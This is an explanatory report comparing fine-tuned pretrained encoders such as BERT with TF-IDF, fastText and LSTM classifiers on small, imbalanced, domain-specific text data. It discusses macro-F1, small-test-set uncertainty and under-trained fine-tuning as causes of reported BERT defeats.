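# Why general-purpose pretrained language models can underperform on small, imbalanced, domain-specific classification data

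## Two ways to build a text classifier, and how they are scored

Text classification assigns each document one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" and "not spam", twenty news topics, or four kinds of repair. For decades people built classifiers by counting words and fitting a simple rule to the counts. Since about 2018 they have usually started with a pretrained language model, a large neural network that developers have trained on a huge body of unlabelled text, usually to predict missing or next words. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of the task. On small, imbalanced collections of specialist documents, the fine-tuned model sometimes performs worse than a word-count classifier.

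Aircraft repair records are one example of imbalanced, domain-specific data. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) classified 5,792 GE Aerospace repair records for one family of cockpit displays by what the technicians had replaced: the processor assembly (43.0% of records), the processor and the key panel together (34.7%), nothing (15.7%) or the key panel alone (6.7%). A smaller repair shop might have 300 labelled records in the same proportions, or 129, 104, 47 and 20 per class. If it held back a fifth of each class for testing, it would have 16 key-panel records for training and four for testing.

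### Classifiers built on word counts

The plainest way to turn a record into numbers is to list how often each word of the vocabulary occurs in it. The GE texts that describe the repair use 1,403 distinct words, so each record becomes a list of 1,403 counts, nearly all of them zero. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) then weights each count by how unusual the word is:

TF-IDF of word w in document d = (count of w in d) × log(N / number of documents that contain w)

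N is the number of documents. If 250 of 300 records contain "replaced", the logarithm is 0.18. For a word in 30 records it is 2.30, so one occurrence of that word weighs about thirteen times as much as one occurrence of "replaced".

A linear classifier has one weight for each pair of word and class. For each class, it multiplies every TF-IDF value by the matching weight and adds up the products, then predicts the class with the highest total. Logistic regression fits weights that make the training labels probable, and a support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. With four classes and 1,403 words there are 5,612 weights, far more than 240 training records can determine. *Incorporating natural language processing-derived features from pathology reports into machine learning models*, a study of thyroid cancer, warns of overfitting in this situation,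 meaning that the weights fit chance patterns in the training set. The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights.

Word counts do not capture word order. "Processor replaced, key panel serviceable" and "key panel replaced, processor serviceable" have identical counts but belong in different classes. Counting pairs of adjacent words as well distinguishes these two examples, since "panel replaced" occurs in only one of them.

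Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, proposed a slightly richer model, fastText. It gives each word a short vector (ten numbers, in their sentiment experiments), averages the vectors of all the words in the document, and applies a linear rule to the average:

class probabilities = softmax(B A x)

In this formula, x holds the document's normalised word counts, A is the table of word vectors, B holds the class weights, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier learns A and B together, from the labels alone. All classes share A, which matters for rare ones. Joulin and colleagues suggest that ordinary linear classifiers may generalise poorly to classes with few examples because they share nothing between classes.

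A long short-term memory network (LSTM) uses word order. It reads the text word by word and updates a state vector, with trained gates that control how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new word to add. The final state feeds an output layer. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, adds a second pass from the end of the text to the beginning. One layer of 64 units in each direction, over word vectors of 200 numbers, has roughly 136,000 weights. That is small for a neural network, but it is not clear that 240 records are enough to train it. *Not Enough Data?* (2019) describes the LSTM as usually needing a lot of training data and the SVM as working with little, so grouping them as "simple models" hides a difference in how much data they need.

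### Pretrained encoders

An encoder model turns a text into vectors for a classifier to use and does not generate text. The best-known one is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google and described in *BERT* (2018). It is old for the field, but researchers still benchmark it in 2026. The base version has 12 layers and 110 million weights.

BERT's tokeniser splits the text into pieces from a fixed list of 30,000, so it breaks a specialist word missing from the list into several pieces. It also puts a special marker in front of the text. BERT represents the marker and each piece as a vector of 768 numbers, and each layer recomputes every vector using information from all the others. The vector for "panel" in "key panel" therefore differs from the one in "panel of experts". After the last layer, the marker's vector serves as a summary of the whole text.

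Devlin and colleagues pretrained their model on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The procedure picked 15% of the pieces at random, then blanked out 80% of those, swapped 10% for random pieces and left 10% unchanged. Training adjusted the weights so that the model gave the original piece a high probability in each picked position. The model also had to predict whether one sentence followed another in the original text. Neither task needs human labels. Filling the gap in "the technician replaced the faulty ___" takes some knowledge of grammar and of what tends to break, and researchers pretrain models in the expectation that such knowledge will carry over to tasks with few labels.

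To classify repair records, a developer replaces the word-prediction output with a classification head, a small output layer with random starting weights that maps the summary vector to class scores. For four classes, the head has 4 × 768 = 3,072 weights. Standard fine-tuning then updates both the head and the 110 million pretrained weights. Devlin and colleagues went through the training data three times in batches of 32. For the shop with 240 training records, that comes to 24 updates. The head's starting weights and the order of the examples are both random, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning* that both can change the outcome considerably when there are fewer than 10,000 examples.

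The alternative is a linear probe, which trains only the output layer and leaves the pretrained weights frozen. It uses the same kind of linear rule as the TF-IDF classifier, but applies it to BERT's vectors instead of word counts. Yang, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) tried both methods in *exKidneyBERT* on 242 kidney transplant reports, 87 of which showed a certain type of rejection. Logistic regression on the frozen vectors of a medical BERT found 23% of the rejection cases in the test data, while full fine-tuning found 83%. But a different output layer, which they call a linear neural network, found 77% using the same frozen vectors, so most of the gap came from how they fitted the last layer rather than from freezing the weights.

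### Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of documents that a classifier labels correctly. The other common measures use counts calculated separately for each class. True positives (TP) are documents the classifier correctly assigns to the class, false positives (FP) are documents it wrongly assigns to the class, and false negatives (FN) are documents in the class that it assigns elsewhere.

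precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Macro-F1 = (F1 of class 1 + … + F1 of class K) / K

If a classifier never predicts a class, its precision for that class is zero divided by zero. Wankmüller (2022) calls this undefined in *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems*. The usual convention is to count it as 0, as Opitz and Burst (2019) do in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*.

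When one class is rare, a classifier that ignores the text can have higher accuracy than one that finds most of the rare items. In a dataset of 950 common items and 50 rare ones, a classifier that always predicts the common class has an accuracy of 95%. Its precision on the common class is 0.95 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.974. Its F1 on the rare class is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.487. A second classifier finds 30 of the 50 rare items but also labels 40 common items as rare. It gets 940 items right, for an accuracy of 94%. Its F1 is 0.968 on the common class and 0.5 on the rare one, so its macro-F1 is 0.734. Anyone who cares about the rare class would prefer the second classifier, despite its lower accuracy.

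Some similarly named averages reintroduce the problem. Micro-F1 pools the counts of all classes and equals accuracy when every document gets exactly one label. Weighted F1 weights each class's F1 by the class's share of the data, so the rule that ignores the text scores 0.926.

The choice of measure also changes the conclusion on real data. In *Accurate and Reliable Classification of Unstructured Reports on Their Diagnostic Goal*, Rietberg, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) sorted 823 Dutch MRI reports for multiple sclerosis patients by the purpose of the scan: 531 for progression, 271 for diagnosis and 21 for monitoring. They fine-tuned three Dutch encoders, of which only MedRoBERTa.nl was pretrained on medical text.

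| Classifier | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "progression" | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| BERTje, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| RobBERT, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| MedRoBERTa.nl, fine-tuned | 0.89 | 0.63 |

The four trained classifiers have about the same accuracy, but two of the encoders have a much lower macro-F1 than the word-count classifier. Most of that gap seems to come from the 21 monitoring reports. BERTje was the only encoder that classified a majority of them correctly. Macro-F1's sensitivity to rare classes is also a weakness, because a few documents can change the score noticeably. For the repair shop with four key-panel records in its test set, missing one of them lowers accuracy by 1.7 points and macro-F1 by about 0.04, so a difference of that size between two classifiers may come from a single document.

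Opitz and Burst found that researchers use "macro-F1" for two formulas. One is the average of the per-class F1 scores, as described above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then computes F1 from those two averages. The second score is never lower than the first, can be up to 0.5 higher, and is inflated for classifiers whose errors are lopsided. Opitz and Burst recommend the first formula. Rietberg and colleagues report that version, and under it the fine-tuned RobBERT (0.67) beats a random forest on TF-IDF features (0.63). Applying the second formula to their precision and recall figures reverses the order, with 0.68 for RobBERT and 0.72 for the random forest, so the choice of formula changes whether pretraining appears to help.

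### What "from scratch" means

Many of the "simple" models that have beaten BERT also relied on pretraining, in the form of word vectors learned from unlabelled text. Each word has one fixed vector, whatever its context. Two popular methods for making these vectors, word2vec and GloVe, are older than BERT. The LSTM that beat BERT in *A Comparison of LSTM and BERT for Small Corpus* (2020) started from GloVe vectors. Joulin and colleagues used no pretrained vectors in the original fastText, but Edwards, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020), in *Go Simple and Pre-Train on Domain-Specific Corpora*, started theirs from vectors trained on a general web crawl or on text from the task's own domain. In a breast cancer study, *A comparative study of zero-shot inference with large language models*, the LSTM used word vectors trained on 110 million clinical notes, more than the 75 million used to pretrain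 the BERT model it was compared with.

A model trained from scratch, properly speaking, starts from random weights or word counts and has no pretrained component. Authors are not always strict about this. Ihshaish and colleagues describe one of their networks as trained from scratch although it sits on top of frozen word vectors, and with the vectors changed from general to aviation text its macro-F1 goes from 0.836 to 0.908. Their other results on the repair-action texts show how much can hang on the vectors:

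| Classifier | Unlabelled text behind it | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | none | 0.891 |
| BiLSTM with word2vec | the task's own training records | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM with GloVe | 6 billion words and symbols of general text | 0.861 |
| BiLSTM with aviation word vectors | aviation manuals and standards, plus Wikipedia | 0.910 |

The BiLSTM with vectors from the task's own records is a borderline case, since it has a separate unsupervised stage but uses no outside text. It would be rash to read much into the order of the rows. In an earlier implementation, which Ihshaish and colleagues scored by cross-validation, the BiLSTM with GloVe reached 0.915, so a change of code and test procedure moved that model by more than the whole spread of the table. (GE's computing environment admits no pretrained encoder, which is why BERT is missing.)

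If an LSTM or fastText outperforms BERT, the reason may only be that a little pretraining on relevant text helped more than a lot of pretraining on less relevant text. A win for TF-IDF with a linear classifier is clearer evidence against pretraining, because that method learns only from the task's own data.

### The claim and its candidate explanations

Edwards and colleagues claim that, with small training sets, fastText with word vectors from the right domain does as well as BERT or better, even when BERT has also been pretrained on that domain. Nobody disputes that BERT does better with plenty of balanced data, although the margin can be small. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026), with a dataset of 16,000 diplomatic cables in two nearly equal classes, BERT reached 89.1% accuracy against 86.4%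 for an SVM on TF-IDF features. A pretrained model could do worse than a simple one on small data for several reasons. The fine-tuning may not have trained it properly, or simple models may need fewer examples. The vocabulary and style of the field may be too far from the pretraining text, the model may fail to learn the rare classes, or associations left over from pretraining may bias its predictions. These causes can act together, but if the fine-tuning failed, the result is not evidence about pretraining. Zero-shot classification, where a generative model picks a label from a written description, helps to separate some of these causes because it skips fine-tuning.

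## What direct comparisons of simple and pretrained classifiers found

Edwards and colleagues based their claim on five public datasets: the sentiment of tweets (three labels), the emoji that goes with a tweet (20), news topics (four), the topics of online discussion groups (20) and the verdicts of film reviews (two). From each dataset they drew random training sets of 200 to 5,000 labelled texts. They also trained on the full sets, which ranged from 5,937 to 500,000 texts. They compared logistic regression on word counts, fastText with general or domain word vectors, and BERT. The average macro-F1 over the five datasets was:

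| Labelled texts | Word counts | fastText, general vectors | fastText, domain vectors | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | .432 | .410 | .528 | .257 |
| 500 | .485 | .489 | .562 | .431 |
| 1,000 | .516 | .528 | .580 | .543 |
| 2,000 | .539 | .561 | .596 | .586 |
| 5,000 | .550 | .592 | .612 | .624 |
| All | .579 | .618 | .626 | .680 |

The number of labelled examples above which one type of model overtakes another on a given task is the crossover size. On these averages, BERT overtook word counts between 500 and 1,000 labels, and fastText with domain vectors between 2,000 and 5,000. Measured by accuracy, it passed the domain fastText earlier, between 1,000 and 2,000. The individual datasets differ a great deal:

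| Task | Classes | BERT passes word counts | BERT passes domain fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet sentiment | 3 | 200–500 | 500–1,000 |
| News topics | 4 | 200–500 | 500–1,000 |
| Film reviews | 2 | 500–1,000 | 5,000–28,000 |
| Discussion-group topics | 20 | 1,000–2,000 | 2,000–5,000 |
| Emoji | 20 | 5,000–500,000 | 5,000–500,000 |

The film-review figure for fastText means little because the two models scored nearly the same from 1,000 labels (.836 and .834) to the full set (.879 and .881).

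Most of fastText's early lead came from the domain word vectors. With general vectors, it did slightly worse at 200 labels than a classifier using plain word counts. Edwards and colleagues learned the domain vectors from each dataset's training texts, or from a separate collection of tweets for the two Twitter tasks. A fastText classifier with 200 labelled film reviews could therefore use vectors learned from as many as 28,000 unlabelled ones, while BERT got no extra text about films, news or discussion groups. For the Twitter tasks, they also tried a BERT pretrained on tweets, but it still trailed fastText at 200 labels, scoring .330 against .446 on sentiment and .030 against .108 on emoji.

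The other weakness is that BERT made four passes through the training data regardless of how many texts it contained. With 200 texts in batches of 32, that would be only 28 updates. Its scores at that size suggest it had hardly learned anything. Its macro-F1 on the 20 discussion groups was .04, about what random guessing would get, and its accuracy on film reviews was 54%. The results at the left end of the curve may therefore reflect too few training steps more than the effect of pretraining.

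Edwards and colleagues also tested whether uneven classes caused BERT's lower scores. BERT's macro-F1 was .42 when trained on 1,000 discussion-group texts drawn at random, and .50 when trained on 50 texts from each of the 20 groups. (Their text gives .556, but their table lists that as the film-review score.) The domain fastText model's score hardly changed, from .573 to .568. Balancing the classes helped BERT, but about half of the gap between the two models remained.

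### Many labels in total, few per class

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *When BERT meets Bilbo*, seem to contradict the findings above. They found that BERT scored highest with only a handful of documents per class. The task was to identify a disease from a short Chinese description of a patient's symptoms. One collection had 51,374 records for 805 diseases, and the other had 86,663 records for 44 disease categories. They trained the models on 10% to 100% of the available records and averaged the results over ten random splits. BERT had the highest macro-F1 over all diseases at every training size. BERT trained on 30% of the training data in the first collection, or 40% in the second, scored higher than every other model trained on the full training data.

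The smallest training set for the 805 diseases had only about five records per disease, but still about 4,100 labelled records in total. The smallest set for the 44 categories had about 6,900. Edwards and colleagues found BERT ahead on average at 5,000 labels too, so the two studies largely agree where their training set sizes overlap. Li and colleagues also trained BERT for 40 epochs, a number they chose by monitoring validation loss.

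BERT did worse than two modified word-count SVMs on the rarest diseases, those with at most two records in 10,000, when each had a single training document. For each disease, these SVMs selected the two most informative words, then raised a word's count whenever a document contained a near-synonym, identified with word vectors. Over the whole range of training sizes, BERT scored higher than the plain SVM on the 89 rarest diseases in the first collection, with an average of about .38 against .30. The LSTM scored zero on them.

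Even when a rare disease had one example in this experiment, thousands of records of other diseases were available to adapt BERT to the language of symptoms. The experiment therefore does not show how BERT would perform with 20 labelled documents in total. A repair shop with 240 training records does not have thousands of other records to adapt the model.

### Small neural networks against BERT

In *Automatic detection of procedural knowledge in robotic-assisted surgical texts*, Bombieri, Rospocher and colleagues (2021) used a far smaller dataset of 1,958 sentences from descriptions of robotic surgery. The classifier had to decide whether each sentence described an action by the surgeon or robot (64% of sentences) or something else (36%). They used ten-fold cross-validation, so every sentence was tested once, and chose the settings on separate validation data.

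| Classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | .562 |
| TF-IDF with random forest | .686 |
| fastText | .767 |
| BiLSTM on fastText vectors | .857 |
| BERT | .851 |
| ClinicalBERT | .860 |

ClinicalBERT is a BERT with further pretraining on hospital notes. It classified only about ten more sentences correctly than the BiLSTM out of 1,958, which is effectively a tie. This is striking because the BiLSTM's word vectors came from the surgical dataset itself. But the result doesn't support using word counts, which scored at least 16 points below BERT. The logistic regression found only 20% of the sentences without an action, which is very poor for a class that makes up a third of the data, so the baseline may have been badly set up. ClinicalBERT passed a macro-F1 of .8 with just 400 sentences.

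In *A comparative study on deep learning models for text classification*, Lu, Ehwerhemuepha and Rakovski (2022) found a clearer disadvantage for BERT. They used 1,237 hospital discharge summaries for 16 separate yes-or-no tasks, one per disease, with between 5% and 73% of patients affected. BERT did poorly on all 16 tasks. A small transformer (the type of network that BERT is built from) with one layer instead of twelve and no pretraining had the highest F1 on 15 of them.

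Lu and colleagues suggest that BERT did worse because it was pretrained on general text and could read only 512 word pieces per document, while their summaries averaged 557 words even after cleaning. The training setup is a simpler possible explanation. They trained BERT for three epochs and the other networks for 20, and kept the software's default learning rate for all of them. With about 930 training documents in batches of 32, BERT received 87 updates and the other networks received 580. The 2020 comparison in which an LSTM beat BERT on a small corpus raises a similar doubt.

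### Contests on unequal terms

Wahba, Madhavji and Steinbacher (2022), in *A Comparison of SVM against Pre-trained Language Models (PLMs) for Text Classification*, concluded that pretrained models bring no significant gain over a linear SVM. They fine-tuned four encoders for three epochs on each of four datasets. The dataset closest to this report's subject is a private collection of IT support tickets with many technical terms and very uneven classes. The SVM and all four encoders scored .79 on it, a fair result for the SVM, but the collection has 194,488 tickets, so the result isn't evidence about small data. On the smallest dataset, 2,225 BBC news articles, the SVM and the best encoder both scored .98, which left almost no room for either to outperform the other.

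The SVM won outright only on the discussion-group data, by .93 to .92. Wahba and colleagues had left in the headers, footers and quoted passages, and without them the SVM's score fell by 15%. A header can identify the group by itself, whatever the message says. Zainab and colleagues had the same problem with diplomatic cables. Logistic regression on TF-IDF was 99% accurate on the raw cables, in which codes such as "(S)" for secret mark the paragraphs, and 86% accurate on the cleaned dataset. A word-count model can use such a clue once it appears in a few training documents.

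On the full discussion-group dataset, the word-count baseline of Edwards and colleagues has a macro-F1 of only .53, while other researchers have reached .90 with a linear SVM. Text cleaning may also explain part of this gap, as may different data splits, but its size suggests that the baseline was weak. If so, a good word-count model would remain competitive with BERT beyond the 500 to 1,000 labels that Edwards and colleagues found on average.

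A comparison can also unfairly favor the simple classifier. In *Benchmarking Logistic Regression, SVM, Naive Bayes, and IndoBERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis*, Zahra, Afifah and colleagues (2026) classified Indonesian product reviews as positive, neutral or negative. A linear SVM on TF-IDF features had a macro-F1 of .551, and IndoBERT, an Indonesian encoder, had .509. But the SVM was trained on about 52,000 reviews and IndoBERT on only about 1,800, because of limited computing power, and the two were tested on different data. Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in data was the main cause of the gap. IndoBERT came within a point of logistic regression (.516) with about 1/29 of the training data, which is, if anything, evidence in favor of pretraining. Accuracy is misleading here too, since their naive Bayes classifier labelled 97.5% of the reviews correctly but had a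 macro-F1 of .329.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, gave the encoders better conditions, training them for up to 20 epochs and ending early if they stopped improving. They tested on 22 datasets with repeated splits. None of the datasets is small by this report's standards (the smallest has 5,000 texts), but the results show which kinds of task suit classifiers based on word counts. RoBERTa, in the last column, is a successor to BERT that was pretrained for longer on more text.

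| Dataset | Average words per text | Best linear model | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion-group topics (20 Newsgroups) | 96 | 89.8 | 85.4 | 86.8 |
| Research topics (WOS-5736) | 201 | 91.7 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Types of web page (WebKB) | 209 | 71.4 | 83.2 | 83.0 |
| Types of question (TREC) | 10 | 68.8 | 87.6 | 95.5 |
| Yelp reviews | 132 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 97.9 |
| Film-review sentences (SST2) | 19 | 79.1 | 91.5 | 93.2 |

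The scores are macro-F1 in percent. Linear models won on two topic datasets, where particular words identify the subject. BERT led by about 8 to 17 points on seven of the eight sentiment and opinion datasets. The exception is the Yelp reviews, which are long enough that a bad review probably contains several plainly negative words. The results on the web pages show that length alone does not determine which model wins. The amount of data does not determine it either. On 860,424 medical abstracts with extremely uneven classes, BERT scored 75.8 and the SVM scored 80.4. RoBERTa reached 81.8 on the same abstracts, so the problem was with BERT or how it was trained, not a general limit of pretrained encoders.

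In the closest recent match to this report's subject, BERT scored lower than two simpler models. *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers on 3,695 Chinese hospital notes from 66 patients. Of these notes, 11% mentioned a reason to protect the patient's stomach lining with preventive medication. The study kept all of a patient's notes in the same part of the data, so no model could score higher by recognising a patient. The training set had 2,558 notes, 239 of them positive. CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees, reached an F1 of .727 on the positive class with TF-IDF features. TextCNN, a small neural network, reached .718, and a Chinese BERT reached .628.

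The scores imply that CatBoost found 52 of the 68 positive test notes with 23 false alarms, while BERT found 49 with 39 false alarms. But the two models ranked positive notes above negative ones about equally well (.935 and .934, where 1 is perfect). F1 depends on the threshold for a positive answer, which Jiang and colleagues set using notes from ten patients. Of those notes, 18% were positive, compared with 12% in the test set, so a badly placed threshold may explain some of BERT's deficit. BERT also received at most 128 word pieces of each note, while TextCNN received up to 512. Still, this BERT was trained for five epochs with an automatic search for good settings, so the result is harder to dismiss as a training failure.

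Newer encoders have done better, at least where the categories are hard to tell apart. Mohseni and Spanakis (2026), in *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, tested ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, on conversations between people and a chatbot. The training set had 1,632 conversations labelled by a generative model, and the test set had 200 with labels that two people had reviewed. TF-IDF with logistic regression did about as well as ModernBERT at detecting whether the user wanted legal guidance, with a macro-F1 of .839 against .813 for the base version and .845 for the large one. Phrases about forms, deadlines and options are probably enough for this task. ModernBERT did better at sorting the requests into 14 unevenly distributed areas of law, where the base and large versions scored .646 and .671 and TF-IDF scored .559. That task had only 750 training conversations, with a handful for each of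 the rarest topics.

The encoder also did better in most other recent comparisons. It led by about four points of macro-F1 in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) and in *Baszta* (2026), which deals with unsafe content in Polish. In *Function-based Labels for Complementary Recommendation* (2025), ModernBERT reached a macro-F1 of .911, compared with .826 for an SVM and about .71 for a small convolutional network, which came last. In *Classification of psychiatry clinical notes by diagnosis*, the encoders' advantage was clearest when the researchers did not rebalance the classes. However, in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025), BERT did worse than TF-IDF on an extremely imbalanced dataset.

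These studies can't show how often simple classifiers beat BERT, because they are not a random sample and a surprising defeat of BERT is easier to publish than an expected win. Rostam and Kertész (2025), in *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification*, reviewed 41 articles, found that performance varied considerably between fields, and named publication bias as a risk. A cautious reading suggests that simple classifiers rarely beat a well-trained encoder outright above a couple of thousand labels, but often nearly match it. *Domain Adaptation for Sparse-Data Settings* (2022) similarly found that, in specialist fields with few labels, pretrained models did best on every task, but methods needing much less computation were not far behind.

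### Why small, skewed test sets settle little

Many of these contests turn on a few documents. Suppose that a test set has 20 documents of the rare class and a classifier finds 14, a recall of 0.70. The Wilson interval gives a range of true recall values that are compatible with such a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed recall, n is the number of rare-class documents in the test set, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.70 and n = 20, the interval runs from 0.48 to 0.85. A second classifier that finds 17 of the 20 has an interval from 0.64 to 0.95. The two intervals overlap over most of their length, even though the second classifier looks much better.

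Test sets this small are not unusual. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the test sets for the two rarest diseases had 17 and 21 positive summaries. The results were averaged over ten random splits, which reduces the effect of chance somewhat, but every split drew on the same 67 patients with the rarest disease. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, which had 68 positive notes, the interval for recall is 0.65 to 0.85 for CatBoost and 0.60 to 0.81 for BERT. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula assumes independent documents and all 68 notes came from eight patients.

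Two classifiers may differ in quality even when their intervals overlap. Since both label the same documents, a better comparison uses the documents that exactly one of them gets right, as McNemar's test does. Of the 84 legal requests in Mohseni and Spanakis's test set, ModernBERT-large put 64 in the right area of law and TF-IDF 57. If, for example, ModernBERT was right on ten requests that TF-IDF got wrong, and wrong on three that TF-IDF got right, two equally good classifiers would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. Mohseni and Spanakis ran this test on all their pairs of models and found no significant difference. Macro-F1 is even less reliable, since five of the 12 topics in the test set had five examples or fewer.

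None of these calculations covers the luck of training, and Mohseni and Spanakis, for instance, trained each model only once.

Estimating a recall of 0.70 to within five percentage points either way takes about 320 rare-class test documents. Key-panel repairs make up 6.7% of records, so the test set would need nearly 4,800 records. GE's whole collection of 5,792 is barely enough, and a small repair shop will never have that many. Cross-validation helps because it uses every labelled document as a test item once, but a shop with 20 key-panel records would still have only 20 to test on.

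### What sets the crossover size

The number of labels a pretrained model needs to outperform a simple classifier depends heavily on which simple classifier it is compared with. Edwards and colleagues' BERT needed 500 to 1,000 labels to outperform a word-count classifier and at least twice as many to outperform fastText with domain vectors, on the same tasks and with the same training. If a field has plenty of unlabelled text and the developer uses it only for the simple model, the pretrained model needs more labels to overtake it.

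The result also depends on the task. When single words identify the class, as with research topics, a linear model can match or beat BERT even with thousands of labels. When the meaning depends on how words combine, or the texts are too short to contain many clues, the pretrained encoder overtakes the linear model with fewer labels. Such tasks can still be hard for pretrained models. In *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, a 2026 study of African languages, news topic classifiers trained on 400 labels reached on average 90% of the macro-F1 they had with all the data, while sentiment classifiers reached only 78%. Harder tasks slow learning for both kinds of model, and the number of labels at which the encoder overtakes the linear model depends on which one slows more.

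With more classes, a pretrained model seems to need more labels to overtake a simple one, since 200 labels spread over 20 classes leave about ten for each. Edwards and colleagues found that BERT needed more labels to beat word counts on both 20-class tasks than on the three- and four-class tasks. But the number of labels per class doesn't predict the outcome by itself, because BERT led on a task with 805 diseases that had about five records each and more than 4,000 in total. The result can also depend on the measure. With 1,000 discussion-group texts, BERT beat word counts on accuracy (.485 to .453) but trailed on macro-F1 (.42 to .45).

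Differences in training may explain more of the spread in results than any property of the data. BERT did worse than a word-count classifier on 20 discussion topics with 1,000 labelled documents after four epochs, whereas ModernBERT did better than one on 14 legal topics with 750 labelled documents after ten epochs, with extra weight on the rare classes. The encoders and texts also differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. But if BERT does poorly on small datasets because it gets too few updates, the crossover sizes that Edwards and colleagues measured are too high, and developers could lower them by training for more updates, without labelling more documents.

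## Fine-tuning that never trained properly

Some of BERT's reported defeats probably come from how researchers fine-tuned it rather than from pretraining itself. The clearest sign is that, for two of the defeats, a second team trained the same kind of model on the same data and got a much better score.

### BERT on 150 kinds of request

In *A Comparison of LSTM and BERT for Small Corpus*, Ezen-Can tested both models on short requests to a chatbot, such as asking for a translation or reporting a damaged card. Each request has one of 150 intents (things the user may want done) or is out of scope, meaning the chatbot can't help with it. The training set has 100 requests for each intent and 100 out-of-scope ones. An LSTM with GloVe word vectors labelled 70.08% of the test requests correctly, and BERT labelled 67.15%. On the validation data, the LSTM's relative lead fell from about 16% with a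 quarter of the training set to about 2% with 80% of it. Ezen-Can concluded that BERT overfits small datasets more than a simple LSTM does.

The team that built the dataset had already fine-tuned BERT on it, with far better results. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, report accuracy on the 150 intents and recall on the out-of-scope requests separately, so comparing the two papers takes some arithmetic. The test set has 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope requests, which gives this overall accuracy for BERT:

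(0.969 × 4,500 + 0.403 × 1,000) / 5,500 = 86.6%

The same sum works for their other classifiers. Run backwards, it gives the out-of-scope recall of Ezen-Can's LSTM.

| Classifier | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText (Larson and colleagues) | 89.0% | 9.7% | 74.6% |
| SVM on word counts (Larson and colleagues) | 91.0% | 14.5% | 77.1% |
| Convolutional network with GloVe (Larson and colleagues) | 91.2% | 18.9% | 78.1% |
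| BERT (Larson and colleagues) | 96.9% | 40.3% | 86.6% |
| LSTM with GloVe (Ezen-Can) | 69.7% | about 72% | 70.1% |
| BERT (Ezen-Can) | not given | not given | 67.2% |

Ezen-Can's BERT scored nearly 20 points lower than Larson and colleagues' BERT. The out-of-scope requests can't explain this gap, because even if every correct answer from Ezen-Can's BERT was on an in-scope request, its in-scope accuracy would be at most 82%, compared with 96.9% for Larson and colleagues' model. The winning LSTM also did worse than the word-count SVM and even fastText, the weakest classifier in the 2019 comparison.

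Nobody has documented the cause of the gap. Ezen-Can gives a learning rate for BERT (0.00002, a usual value) but not the number of epochs, the batch size or the number of runs. Too little training would produce the same pattern that Ezen-Can attributes to overfitting, because with a fixed number of epochs, a quarter of the data means a quarter of the updates. High accuracy on the training data would point to overfitting and low accuracy to undertraining, but Ezen-Can gives only validation and test scores. Undertraining may not fully explain the gap either. The LSTM's low in-scope accuracy, and an out-of-scope recall higher than any that Larson and colleagues measured, suggest that the two studies' set-ups differed in some way that affected both models.

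Larson and colleagues also tested the models on a smaller training set and an imbalanced one. When they halved the training set to 50 requests per intent, BERT's in-scope accuracy fell by only half a point, to 96.4%. When they varied the number of requests per intent between 25, 50, 75 and 100, it was 96.3%. The SVM lost slightly more in both cases. BERT showed no sign of collapsing, though the imbalance was mild and both training sets still contained thousands of requests.

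### A frozen BERT against a dictionary

In *Introducing an Interpretable Deep Learning Approach to Domain-Specific Dictionary Creation* (2023), Häffner, Hofer and colleagues estimated how many people had died in armed conflict in a given country and month from written reports on that month. The target is the logarithm of the deaths, so the task is regression, not classification, but the data are similarly skewed because in most months nobody died. They trained a small network on word counts and used it to assign each word a weight, producing a dictionary of conflict terms. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) that used the dictionary reached an R² of 0.64, accounting for 64% of the variation in the target. ConfliBERT, a BERT pretrained on text about political violence, reached 0.60.

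Wang (2023), in *On Finetuning Large Language Models*, pointed out that Häffner and colleagues had frozen all of ConfliBERT except the output layer, which has 769 weights. The frozen part included the layer just below, which turns the marker's vector into the summary of the text. ConfliBERT has no pretrained weights for that layer, so its 0.6 million weights were frozen at random values. This left the output layer worse off than an ordinary linear probe, because it received the pretrained vectors only after a random layer had scrambled them.

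| Model | R² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary with random forest | 0.64 | 1.59 |
| ConfliBERT, output layer only | 0.60 | 1.75 |
| ConfliBERT, all layers | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| ConfliBERT, all layers, longer inputs | 0.80 | 0.87 |

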